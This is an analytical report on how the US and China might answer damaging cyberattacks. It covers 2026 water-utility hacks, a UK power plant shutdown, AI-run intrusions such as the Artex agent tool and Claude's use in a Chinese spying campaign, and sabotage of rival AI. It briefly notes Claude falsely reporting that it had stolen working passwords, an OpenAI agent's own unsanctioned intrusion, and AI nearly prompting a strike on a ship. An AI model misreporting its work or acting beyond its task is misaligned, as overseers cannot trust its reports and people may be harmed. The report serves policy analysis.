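NotPetya is probably the best guide to how the United States would respond to a damaging Chinese attack. Russian military hackers put malware into an update for Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Although the attack came from a nuclear power and did billions of dollars' worth of damage, the United States took about eight months to blame Russia publicly and another month to impose sanctions. The response may have been mild because most of the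 harm to American companies looked accidental, and because the losses were scattered across company accounts, where few voters would notice them.

Many more people noticed the Colonial Pipeline attack, because drivers on the East Coast queued for petrol. The hackers were a Russian-speaking criminal gang, so the United States had no obvious military target. President Biden raised the problem with Vladimir Putin at a summit in Geneva. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), the attack also led to security rules for pipelines and other infrastructure, and Trump has kept them. The Biden administration tried to introduce a similar rule for water utilities in 2023 but withdrew it after Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and in 2026 hackers hit a water utility in Arkansas.

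Governments sometimes retaliate in kind. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* lists an Iranian attempt in April 2020 to poison Israeli water by raising its chlorine levels. The next month a cyberattack disrupted an Iranian port, and *The Washington Post* reported that Israel was behind it. Trying to poison civilians is among the most provocative uses of hacking, but the attempt failed, and Israel's reported response delayed some ships and lorries.

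The best-known exception is also Israeli. In May 2019 the Israeli military said it had stopped an attempted cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. Commentators described this as the first time a country had immediately answered a hack with an air strike. But the hack had already failed, Hamas had fired hundreds of rockets at Israel that weekend, and Israel was already bombing targets across Gaza. The hackers' office was probably one more military target in that battle.

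Israel's strike in Gaza, the one clear case of bombing hackers, is therefore weak evidence of how two countries at peace would act. Israel also had a much stronger military than its opponent, which couldn't threaten it with nuclear weapons. An American strike on a hackers' office in Shanghai would carry risks that Israel didn't face.

### Iran's attacks on American water in 2026

The most recent evidence also comes from a war. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, hackers with ties to Iran destroyed data at Stryker, an American medical technology company. In late July, hackers disrupted water utilities across the United States.

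A water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, arrived on a Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours, while the town drew on a backup tank (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The town held its annual Pie Day a few days later as planned.

The effects were slightly worse in other places. Officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water. The FBI said some utilities lost pressure and there was flooding. The hackers had changed the passwords and network addresses on the devices that run pumps and valves, so operators could no longer monitor or control them. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and a few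 in other states. CSIS puts the total at about 100 municipalities in at least 12 states. Rob Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin he couldn't recall "this many targets at once with operational impact".

The hacking was simple. The hackers looked for control devices exposed to the internet, many of which still had the manufacturer's default password. CSIS's view is that they attacked whatever was easy to reach and hoped to frighten people. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, thought that Iran wanted to show it could cut off water to military bases and data centres, but the choice of towns like Braham fits CSIS's view better.

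### A president who said it hadn't happened

On 31 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible. The same day, Trump told his cabinet, "I don't think there was an Iranian cyberattack." He said Minnesota was behind it, because the state was "grossly incompetent". Sherman and Jacobson note in *Trump blames Minnesota for water systems cyber attack* (2026) that the FBI had already reported similar attacks in at least seven states.

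By 10 August the agencies were confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had carried out the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but the government had not formally attributed it. Officials were still debating which part of the Guards was responsible. One person familiar with the matter said there might be some reluctance to contradict the president.

CSIS suggests that Trump may have been protecting negotiations with Iran. If he had blamed Tehran, he would have been under pressure to respond, and the talks might have collapsed. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that Minnesota has a Democratic governor whom Trump likes to criticise. Either way, Trump made it harder for the two parties to agree on a culprit. Such agreement was one of the factors that increased support for retaliation in Kreps and Das's experiment.

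Yet four months earlier, in its March cyber strategy, his own administration had listed water treatment among the services that foreign hackers disrupt, and warned that America's adversaries would "increasingly feel the consequences of their actions". Publicly threatening to punish hackers evidently doesn't oblige a president to admit that an attack has happened.

The United States did punish some Iranian hackers in August, but apparently not for the water attacks. Route Fifty's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned five Iranians as part of a much larger package. The Record's *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* reports that they belonged to a group working for Iran's intelligence ministry, and that officials accused the group of breaking into government offices and companies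 since 2023. The agencies blamed the water attacks on the Revolutionary Guards, a separate organisation.

The United States may also have responded in secret. CSIS thought it highly likely that the United States would hack Iran in return. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish such a hack from the rest of the war.

### Why the war makes this hard to interpret

An American air strike in August could have been a response to the water attacks or one that was already planned. The timing of the fighting is weak evidence that the attacks didn't lead to heavier bombing. According to Financial News (2026), fighting resumed around the start of September after a lull of more than a month. If that's right, the weeks just after the water attacks were among the quieter ones of the war. When the United States struck again, it hit two missile launchers on an Iranian island. However, the lull probably had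 more to do with the negotiations than with restraint over hacking.

These hacks also came after military force, while the question for the United States and China is whether a hack would lead to it. The United States had already been bombing Iran for months, so Iran wasn't risking a war by hacking water utilities. CSIS reports that the CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility and called the hacks retaliation for attacks on Iranian infrastructure and on Minab, a town where a strike had hit a school. CSIS also raises the possibility that Iran's leaders never ordered the hacks, since the war had damaged their communications and Iran had spread out its command after the United States targeted its top leaders.

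CSIS concludes that the attacks weren't escalation. That seems right in this case, because the harm was tiny compared with that of the air war, but it's less convincing as a general rule. In peacetime, the same attacks would have been the most widespread disruption of American utilities by a foreign government that anyone could remember. A president who had no talks to protect and wasn't already bombing the hackers' country might well have described them differently.

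Iran-linked hackers also kept attacking, and reportedly moved on to electricity and telecommunications networks in September, according to Segal and Ferren. The mild public response may have encouraged them, or they may have continued because opponents in a war keep attacking each other.

### The British power plant

In July, hackers forced a small British power plant offline, according to a report in *The Telegraph* that Stan (2026) relays in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) reports that nobody lost power and that officials said the wider grid was never at risk.

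Markus Mueller, of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, called the plant attack a "major escalation" from the water attacks. He was thinking of what could have happened, since a hacker who controls a plant's turbine or boiler could do real damage and endanger workers. The UK government says that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one. Taking a small plant offline for four days falls far short of that standard.

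The public didn't learn about the shutdown until late August, when a newspaper reported it. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, then said the government had briefed the heads of energy companies and sent them more security advice. The shutdown lasted four days, far longer than the couple of hours that Braham's pump was out, but the government faced even less pressure to respond because no household had noticed anything.

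### Deaths, duration and visibility

Deaths seem the most likely trigger for force. They are central to the American legal threshold, and in the experiments they increased support for air strikes more than economic losses did. But this is a prediction, because no government is publicly known to have killed people directly by hacking. In one of the nearest cases, a London hospital trust said in 2025 that a ransomware attack the year before had delayed a patient's blood test, and that the delay was one of several factors in the patient's death. Linking a death like that to an attack takes months, and the public may never feel the anger that Shandler and colleagues found in people who watched a news report.

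The evidence on duration is weaker. The outages so far have lasted hours or days, and none of the experiments described above tested whether a long blackout provokes people more than a short one. A long one probably would, mainly because more people would suffer and die. It would also give investigators time to identify the culprit, which could make retaliation easier to justify, but diplomats would have more time to prevent retaliation.

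Visible damage makes it hard for a government to do nothing. The petrol queues in 2021 led to a conversation between presidents and a set of regulations, while the shutdown of the British plant led to a briefing. But visible damage hasn't been enough to cause a military response, and a leader can sometimes deny the cause even when everyone can see the effects. Trump could blame Minnesota partly because the water was soon running again, and he would have found that much harder if people had died.

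Whether the two sides are already at war seems to affect the use of force more than any of these. Israel bombed Hamas's hackers in the middle of a battle. But even during a war, the United States didn't publicly treat the disruption of a hundred water systems as a reason to do anything new.

NotPetya suggests that even if a cyberattack between the United States and China caused billions of dollars in losses, the response would probably be sanctions rather than military strikes, as long as nobody died and the harm looked partly accidental. There is no similar precedent for a two-week blackout in January, when people would be dying from cold and failed medical equipment while officials were still working out who was responsible.

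## What has AI changed in China-linked intrusions so far?

Hackers linked to China have used AI models to do much of the work in several intrusions since 2025. None of these intrusions is publicly known to have killed anyone or damaged machinery, so they are more like the OPM theft than a two-week blackout. But they give a first look at how AI changes hackers' work and whether governments react differently.

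### From Anthropic's discovery to Taiwan

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to run a spying campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

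Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, but it published little technical evidence that outsiders could check. The company also handled most of the response, closing the hackers' accounts, warning the victims and telling the authorities. A House committee later asked its chief executive to testify.

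Google (2026) observed that in the last three months of 2025, hackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware more productively. That finding covers hackers in general and doesn't single out China.

The next case was in Taiwan, where a tool built from AI agents attacked government systems for four days in early July 2026. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) relays the findings of the Israeli security firm Dream, which investigated the attack. Up to eight agents mapped 21 systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

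Dream called this the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Dream sells cyber defences to governments, so it has a reason to overstate the importance of such attacks, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an intruder had used AI agents against government agencies. The ministry named no culprit and reported no disruption. A link to China is suspected, but less strongly than in Anthropic's case.

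The turn towards energy companies looks less like ordinary spying than the rest of the activity does. But Lee doesn't report that the agents got into those companies, and an automated tool may target a company without anyone planning to sabotage it.

In late August the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware writing to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and other open models, which anyone can download and run. This is decent evidence that AI made the groups busier, but volume is a poor measure of harm. Taiwan's National Security Bureau had already counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024. When Lee visited in July, people kept mentioning that number without sounding alarmed, and the government seemed in no hurry to respond.

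### A security tool in the wrong hands

The Artex breaches matter more for US-China relations because they reached systems that American spies and police use. Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, released Artex in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing. Its users describe a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents work towards it with little further help.

Hackers were misusing Artex by August. On 8 October Li posted a statement denying responsibility for any crimes committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). He also took the code down, but other people already had copies.

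The removal doesn't seem to have slowed the tool's spread. ThreatRoundup, a security news site, reports that 8,427 Artex control consoles were visible on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after Li removed the code. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so there must be fewer hackers than consoles.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, says that hackers had used Artex against ten kinds of organisation, including banks, hospitals and defence companies. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The FBI also warned that Artex let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once.

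The two campaigns the FBI described in most detail don't look like Chinese state spying. In one, thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, hackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. According to the FBI's alert, this gave them access to more than 2,250 other organisations, but the version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

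Twelve days later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named Salt Typhoon, the group that spied through American phone companies, as one of the tool's users. Microsoft described Artex's benefit to such groups in fairly modest terms, saying it helped them "accelerate their existing workflows".

### The CIA, the FBI and the farm payments

News of the breaches came out over a few weeks in which Trump also travelled to China.

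| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 November | The FBI warns about Artex |
| 18 November | Trump gives an interview in Shenzhen, around the time of a summit with Xi |
| 20 November | CNN reports an apparent breach of an FBI database, and the Agriculture Department confirms a cyber threat |
| 24 November | The breach of a system used by the CIA becomes public |
| 4 December | *The New York Times* reports that officials think China-linked hackers were very likely responsible |
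| 5 December | The FBI issues a broader warning about AI-enabled attacks |

Analysts at several spy agencies used the unclassified CIA system to study open-source intelligence, which comes from news reports, commercial satellites, data brokers and other sources that aren't secret. A source told Starks (2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*) that the hackers caused a disruption but that the exposure was limited and no classified network was involved. Cooper (2026, *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*) quotes an unnamed person as saying the problem had been resolved.

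Even so, the data could be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that a hacker who could see analysts' searches would get a good idea of American intelligence priorities and blind spots. It isn't public whether these hackers saw any searches.

Less is known about the FBI breach. The database was the National Crime Information Center, which police across the country use to check for records such as arrest warrants and stolen cars. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI had made no public statement about it by 4 December. Nobody has said publicly that the hackers copied many of the records, but if they did, they might learn whom American police were looking for.

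The Agriculture Department case had the most visible effect, because the applications used to pay farmers went offline. None of the main Chinese intrusions since 2015 had visibly interrupted a public service. The department said only that a cyber threat had forced the applications offline, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether the intruder disabled them or the department shut them down to contain the intruder. This matters quite a lot for classifying the breach, because an outage caused by the defence wouldn't show a step from espionage towards disruption.

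Americans had other reasons to suspect a cyberattack that month. Microsoft's office software failed on 12 November, and the next day aviation officials grounded flights nationwide for hours, followed by problems at large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking these outages to Artex. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said they came largely from organisations rushing to patch their systems before hackers with AI tools could exploit them. If he was right, fear of AI-enabled attacks caused more disruption that month than any known Chinese intrusion.

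It was easy to confuse a break-in with a system failure. Starks listed the NSA among the agencies hackers had broken into, while the NSA said some of its systems had failed during routine maintenance.

### How strong is the case against China?

The officials who spoke to the *Times* were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the CIA's system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They were less sure about the FBI and the Agriculture Department, though some officials and experts thought China-affiliated hackers had likely breached those too.

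YAC News reports that they cited as evidence the use of Artex, other forensic details, and the choice of targets. The use of Artex is weak evidence by itself. Microsoft has seen both Chinese groups and two North Korean groups use it, and at least one criminal gang, based in Cambodia, has used it too. The choice of targets is a little better, since few criminals would want to know what CIA analysts were reading. But Russia or North Korea would also want to know that, and the Agriculture Department's payment systems are a more natural target for a thief than for a spy.

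The officials didn't share most of the forensic details, but SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, studied a server that the hackers appeared to rent and found that they were active during the working day in China. China's investigators made a similar argument about the hackers in its time centre, who mostly worked during the American day. Working hours are a real clue, but a skilled hacker can fake them, and they fit several neighbouring countries almost as well.

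The accusation is plausible. Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026), a translation of the *Times* report, says that Chinese intelligence has put considerable resources into breaking into sensitive American government networks for at least 15 years. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking, told the *Times* that Chinese hackers are often among the first to use a better tool. But the public has only the word of unnamed officials, the kind of attribution that the Congressional Research Service ranks lowest. The officials didn't say whether the hackers worked for the MSS, the military or a contractor.

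China denied it. Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to "politically motivated disinformation". YAC News reports that he also called for international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

### Washington's response

The best-documented American response so far is a series of technical warnings. After its November alert, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December. ("Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI, and doesn't mean the hackers had anything smarter than the usual models.) The notice says hackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. It recommends that organisations let their systems disable stolen passwords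 automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards, because people may respond too slowly.

ThreatRoundup adds that CISA published its own guidance earlier that week, after responding to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at infrastructure organisations.

The FBI did not blame China in either warning. But when the US government disclosed Volt Typhoon in 2023, it blamed China on the same day that it told companies how to find the hackers. The FBI may have left out a culprit because so many unrelated groups use Artex that a warning about the tool is useful without one. Or officials may still not have been confident enough to accuse China publicly.

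Trump reacted mildly, telling Fox News that the second of two recent FBI breaches was "not good" but that "maybe we'll learn things that we would have never learned otherwise". He had also shrugged off Chinese espionage as something both countries do. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the news "a call to action" and wanted the administration to rebuild CISA. AsiaOne reports that CISA had lost staff to job cuts and had gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

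The summit might help explain why Washington stayed quiet. In 2015 and again in 2025, officials told reporters that Washington had held back partly to protect a meeting or a deal with Xi. No one has reported the same about Artex, though, and a simpler explanation for the silence in November is that it wasn't clear who had breached the CIA when Cooper reported it on 24 November. Officials shared their stronger suspicions about two weeks after the trip, when doing so could no longer disrupt it, but they still spoke anonymously.

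The breaches also came to light within days of Xi hosting Trump. Before Xi's visit to Washington in 2015, Beijing reportedly arrested some hackers at American urging. If the officials are right, Chinese leaders may now expect very minor consequences when an intrusion is discovered. Or the hackers, particularly if they were contractors, may never have thought about the diplomatic calendar.

### Why open models make hackers harder to trace

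Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the hackers used a model that ran on the company's systems. Anthropic could see what they asked for, work out how many organisations they were targeting and close their accounts. A hacker who downloads an open model and runs it on a rented server leaves no such records with the model's maker.

Lee argues that this is now giving Chinese hackers an advantage. He says the companies behind Chinese models don't report crimes that involve their products, even when they might be able to notice them. Dream couldn't tell which model the hackers in Taiwan had used. Artex has no model of its own and works with many, including American ones. But the FBI found that hackers' copies of Artex mostly ran on Chinese models, especially cheap versions of DeepSeek.

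Using a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that a hacker is Chinese. Criminals and North Korean hackers have the same reasons to choose one, since Chinese models are cheap and refuse fewer requests.

When intruders use an open model, investigators lose access to an AI company's records, a kind of evidence they had only just gained. They traced the OPM theft, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon without such records, and the older kinds of evidence are still available. Sharing a tool like Artex may hurt attribution more than the open model does, because an intruder's techniques and software are less useful clues when a Chinese spy and a Cambodian gang both rely on it.

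Takedowns may also become less effective. In August the FBI was able to disable QScan and QTRouter because both depended on a few web domains that a court could order seized. But thousands of people run their own copies of Artex, and its author has already tried to withdraw it. Authorities can still seize the server behind a particular campaign, but hackers can install the same free tool on another server.

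### Faster, and easier to notice

The number of simultaneous targets is probably the biggest change. Officials and experts told the *Times* that so many successful break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese hackers and a sign that AI was making access easier. This fits what TeamT5 saw in Taiwan. Britain's cyber agency and some security companies were also tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). However, the FBI had just told everyone what to look for, so victims may have found intrusions in November that they would have missed in September. The official count of Salt Typhoon's victims also grew partly because people had started searching.

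Intrusions have also become faster, which matters more to defenders than to spies. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years, and a spy that patient gains little by getting in within three hours instead of three weeks. Defenders, however, have less time to respond. In 2014, OPM's staff spent two months watching an intruder before removing him. The FBI says that Artex sets off plenty of alarms, but that the attack may be over before anyone can organise a response.

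AI has lowered the skill needed for an intrusion. This probably helps China's best hackers least, because they were already very good. It should help criminals and junior staff at contractors much more, which gives investigators more suspects for any given break-in.

Much else has stayed the same. Constantin reports that Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. Salt Typhoon got into phone companies in much the same way before it had Artex.

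The aims look familiar too. The hackers were after information in the Anthropic and Taiwan cases, and seem to have been in the CIA breach. Infobae reported that it was unclear whether the Artex hackers had gone beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier, similar cases. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so a government would still have someone to hold responsible.

Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that builds offensive hacking tools, said that hackers who move this fast are "trading off on stealth" and "trading off on depth", as quoted by Constantin. Volt Typhoon's operators made the opposite choice and mostly stayed quiet, so intruders like them would have little use for a tool that sets off alarms.

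Lin's point applies to the AI-assisted intrusions that investigators have caught, which are probably the careless ones. Some people using Artex left its name in their traffic, and the FBI tells defenders to search for that name. A more careful group could be using AI slowly and quietly, and would be much less likely to appear in these reports.

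## Would restraint hold if AI made attacks larger or more destructive?

The United States and China would probably continue to show restraint even if spying increased a lot. It's far less certain that they would after an attack that killed people, and AI makes such an attack somewhat more likely, whether by accident or on purpose. Whether restraint holds depends largely on why the two governments have held back so far, because AI affects some of the likely reasons much more than others.

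### What AI does to each reason for restraint

Of the reasons for restraint, mutual spying is the one AI changes least. Both countries' spies will use AI agents, so neither government can act very shocked when it catches the other's. The tolerance might weaken if one country pulled far ahead and the other kept suffering intrusions it couldn't match. But Ferren and colleagues put the American lead in AI at only months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, by most assessments, China already has models with comparable hacking capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

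AI probably makes both countries more exposed to retaliation, at least for now. Ferren and colleagues write that the newest models can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. That should make both governments more careful about starting an exchange of cyberattacks in calm times, but in a crisis it gives them a reason to strike first. The models can also make large amounts of software more secure, which would make people safer. But a country that secured its networks years before its rival would have less to fear from retaliation, and so less reason to hold back.

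Slow attribution has given both governments time to calm down. Shared tools like Artex should keep attribution slow by making culprits harder to identify. But AI may also speed it up, since software can search far more records than people can. OpenAI found an intrusion by one of its own agents only by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Faster attribution wouldn't necessarily preserve restraint, because doubt about the culprit may be part of why the public doesn't demand retaliation.

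A fast answer can also be wrong. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, reported that CNN's sources said in September 2026 that AI had nearly led the US military to attack a Chinese ship believed to be carrying nuclear weapon components. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology industry was too preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. The episode didn't involve hacking, but misjudging who caused a blackout could be similarly dangerous.

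Trade and diplomacy would still give both governments something to lose. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a tariff-reduction deal worth $30 billion, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But AI is now one of the interests in dispute. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that Trump has said beating China is what matters most in the AI race. A president who believed that might give up a tariff deal to win the race.

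Of the reasons for restraint, the lack of visible harm is the one AI is most likely to undermine. AI lets more people attempt more intrusions, including people who don't know how a water plant works, so someone is more likely to cause damage. Skill was arguably never the main obstacle, though. The hackers who disrupted American water utilities in July 2026 needed very little of it, and Volt Typhoon could presumably have caused an outage somewhere years ago. Beijing has apparently chosen not to, and better tools don't obviously change that choice. They probably raise the risk of accidents and reckless acts by contractors more than the risk of a deliberate Chinese attack.

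AI should also make secret retaliation easier by giving officials more operations to choose from at short notice. The Trump administration's March strategy already leads with "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*. But a government fending off hundreds of automated intrusions a week might not notice that one of them was retaliation.

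Nuclear weapons are as frightening with AI as without it, but a government could fear nuclear war less if AI led it to believe it could hack the other side's nuclear controls. In the crisis game that Schneider and colleagues analysed, this kind of overconfidence made players more inclined to attack.

### Much larger espionage

If Chinese hackers used AI to copy the files of every federal agency in a single month, the closest precedents would be the OPM theft and Salt Typhoon. Washington would most likely respond roughly as it did to Salt Typhoon, when it publicly blamed China and sanctioned a contractor. It might add indictments, a takedown and some covert hacking, but it might do less if a summit or a trade deal were at stake.

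Taiwan gives some idea of how a government behaves when attempted intrusions keep rising. Its National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million a day in 2025, about a tenth more than the year before. Lee calls this "espionage on an industrial scale" and argues that it's still espionage as long as the hackers switch nothing off. Taiwan is small and could hardly attack China over hacking, so its restraint doesn't prove much about what Washington would do. But the United States has been patient too. Its best-known response to QTFY, the contractor group behind QScan, was to seize some web domains. QTFY operated from May 2018 until June 2026. It got into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024, and scanned an American election system without success in June 2026.

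AI could make data thefts more damaging without making them more visible. The OPM breach gave Chinese intelligence files on roughly 22 million people, presumably far more than its analysts could read. A model could read every file, compare it with stolen phone records and list the officials who were in debt and had recently called a divorce lawyer. This might do enormous damage to American intelligence, but most voters would never feel it.

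The United States and China usually tolerate each other's spying, but they might not tolerate spying that let one country track the other's nuclear submarines, because those submarines are meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. Nobody is publicly known to have done this by hacking.

### Access to many infrastructure systems at once

In this scenario, AI agents get into hundreds of power, water and transport companies within a few weeks and then wait. The closest precedent is Volt Typhoon. Part of the scenario has already happened. CSIS says that China has penetrated American infrastructure "thoroughly and deeply", including state and municipal systems.

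AI could make large attacks easier to coordinate. Large cyber operations have to be planned and synchronised well in advance, which can keep attackers from achieving their military aims, and the pace at which people work is often the bottleneck (CNAS, 2025). Cutting the power to forty cities in the same hour might take forty teams, each with knowledge of a different control system. If AI agents could do most of that work, hacking would become a more practical tool of escalation than Borghard and Lonergan found it in 2019. CNAS wrote in September 2025 that AI systems were only beginning to be able to carry out complex operations alone. Two months later, Anthropic announced that hackers had got Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign.

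If Washington found the access in peacetime, it would very likely respond as it did to Volt Typhoon, but with more urgency. It would issue warnings, help companies remove the hackers, and order takedowns of any hacking infrastructure it could find. It might finally sanction a Chinese ministry. The response would stay limited because, even with access to hundreds of systems, the hackers would not have cut anyone's power.

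The response is much harder to predict if the discovery comes during a standoff over Taiwan. American lawyers could argue that an armed attack was imminent, and commanders would want to disable the hackers' servers before the hackers acted. They would probably hack the servers rather than fire missiles at them, but Chinese leaders might take even that as the start of the war.

If utilities use AI to find and fix flaws in their systems during a crisis, Chinese hackers who expect to lose their access have some reason to use it first. Utilities should still fix the flaws, but it would be much safer to do most of this before a crisis, because the hackers would gain nothing by attacking in ordinary times.

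### A peacetime outage that kills people

There is no close precedent for a Chinese hack that blacks out an American city in winter and kills people. NotPetya is probably the closest in scale. The attacks on American water utilities are a more similar kind of attack, but they happened during a war and did little harm.

If a Chinese cyberattack killed a few people, Washington would probably respond severely but without military force. The president would have to blame China publicly, impose sanctions that hurt large Chinese companies or banks, and probably order a damaging cyberattack in return. If hundreds died and the public believed the evidence against China, an air strike on a Chinese military hacking unit would become a real possibility. The hack would very likely meet Washington's own definition of an armed attack, and the president would have great trouble excusing it to bereaved families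 by saying that America does the same thing.

These are guesses that rely on surveys about hypothetical attacks. There is only weak evidence that a deadly attack would lead to either restraint or war.

Chinese leaders know roughly how Americans would react, which is the best reason to think they wouldn't order such an attack in peacetime. In *Cyber Redlines and China*, an op-ed from the Institute for Security and Technology, Vish (2026) argues that the United States has largely deterred foreign governments from shutting down hospitals the way criminal gangs do, but has failed to deter less severe hacking that doesn't quite justify a war.

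An accident seems more plausible. Volt Typhoon's hackers seem to have known what to leave alone, but an AI agent told only to map a power company's network might test a command that trips a breaker. Claude wrongly reported in 2025 that it had stolen working passwords, and a similar mistake inside a control system could turn off the heating in a hospital.

Washington would then have to decide, possibly within hours, how much the attacker's intentions mattered. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. In 1998, investigators had time to discover that the intruders in American military networks were teenagers before anyone retaliated. A president who received a high-confidence AI assessment within hours might not wait for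 investigators to finish their work.

### Theft or sabotage of a rival's AI

A government might also hack its rival's AI companies, either to steal a model or to sabotage one. The closest cases to model theft are the commercial espionage that Washington prosecuted in 2014 and Linwei Ding's theft of AI trade secrets from Google. The most likely responses to such a theft are indictments, sanctions and tighter export controls. Washington would be angrier than it was about the OPM files, because it has never accepted commercial theft as normal and because an advanced model has military uses. But copying a model doesn't harm the original, so the theft, like the OPM breach, would cause no visible damage.

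Sabotage is different because the victim loses something. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that governments will resort to it. The paper argues that a country racing to build an AI powerful enough to dominate every other state endangers its rivals' survival, whether or not it keeps control of the AI. The rivals therefore "will act to disable threatening AI projects". Since each side expects this, neither should try to build such an AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear standoff.

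The usual restraints would be weak in this case. A government that thought its survival was at stake wouldn't give up sabotage to save a trade deal, and the two countries' long tolerance of each other's spying doesn't mean they would tolerate attacks on their laboratories. Secrecy might still limit retaliation, because a corrupted training run could look like an ordinary engineering failure, and a victim who wasn't sure of having been attacked would be slow to retaliate. But sabotage that nobody notices can't deter anybody, so a government that wanted to send a warning would eventually have to do something obvious.

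*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default. In its account, states could begin with cyberattacks, move on to secretly corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the factories that supply AI chips. The threat of sabotage would keep the peace only if each government could see what the other was building and stop it.

That second condition is a serious weakness, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. AI companies have strong reasons to protect themselves from hackers, and AI may help them. If they succeeded, the only threat left would be a missile strike on the data centres, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Better security usually makes a cyber conflict safer, but here it could leave a frightened government with no option between doing nothing and going to war.

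AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a similar path. Chinese spies steal an American company's best model, and the US president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on China's main AI project. The attacks do little damage because China has moved much of its computing to an isolated, heavily guarded site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. Each step is a fairly natural response to the one before, though the story isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

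The argument for MAIM depends on leaders believing that a rival is close to decisive superiority, and it isn't clear how they would know. American and Chinese companies have been racing openly, with a gap of months between them, and neither government is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's AI. Perhaps neither believes the stakes are that high yet. However, CSIS thinks American successes in the Iran war probably reinforced Beijing's view that digital infrastructure, including data centres, is an important target in a conflict.

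The closest real case of sabotage is Stuxnet, and Iran seems to have responded with hacking of its own. China or the United States would most likely also retaliate covertly for similar sabotage, probably against the other side's AI companies. But Iran had few better options, while China and the United States both have missiles that could reach a data centre.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

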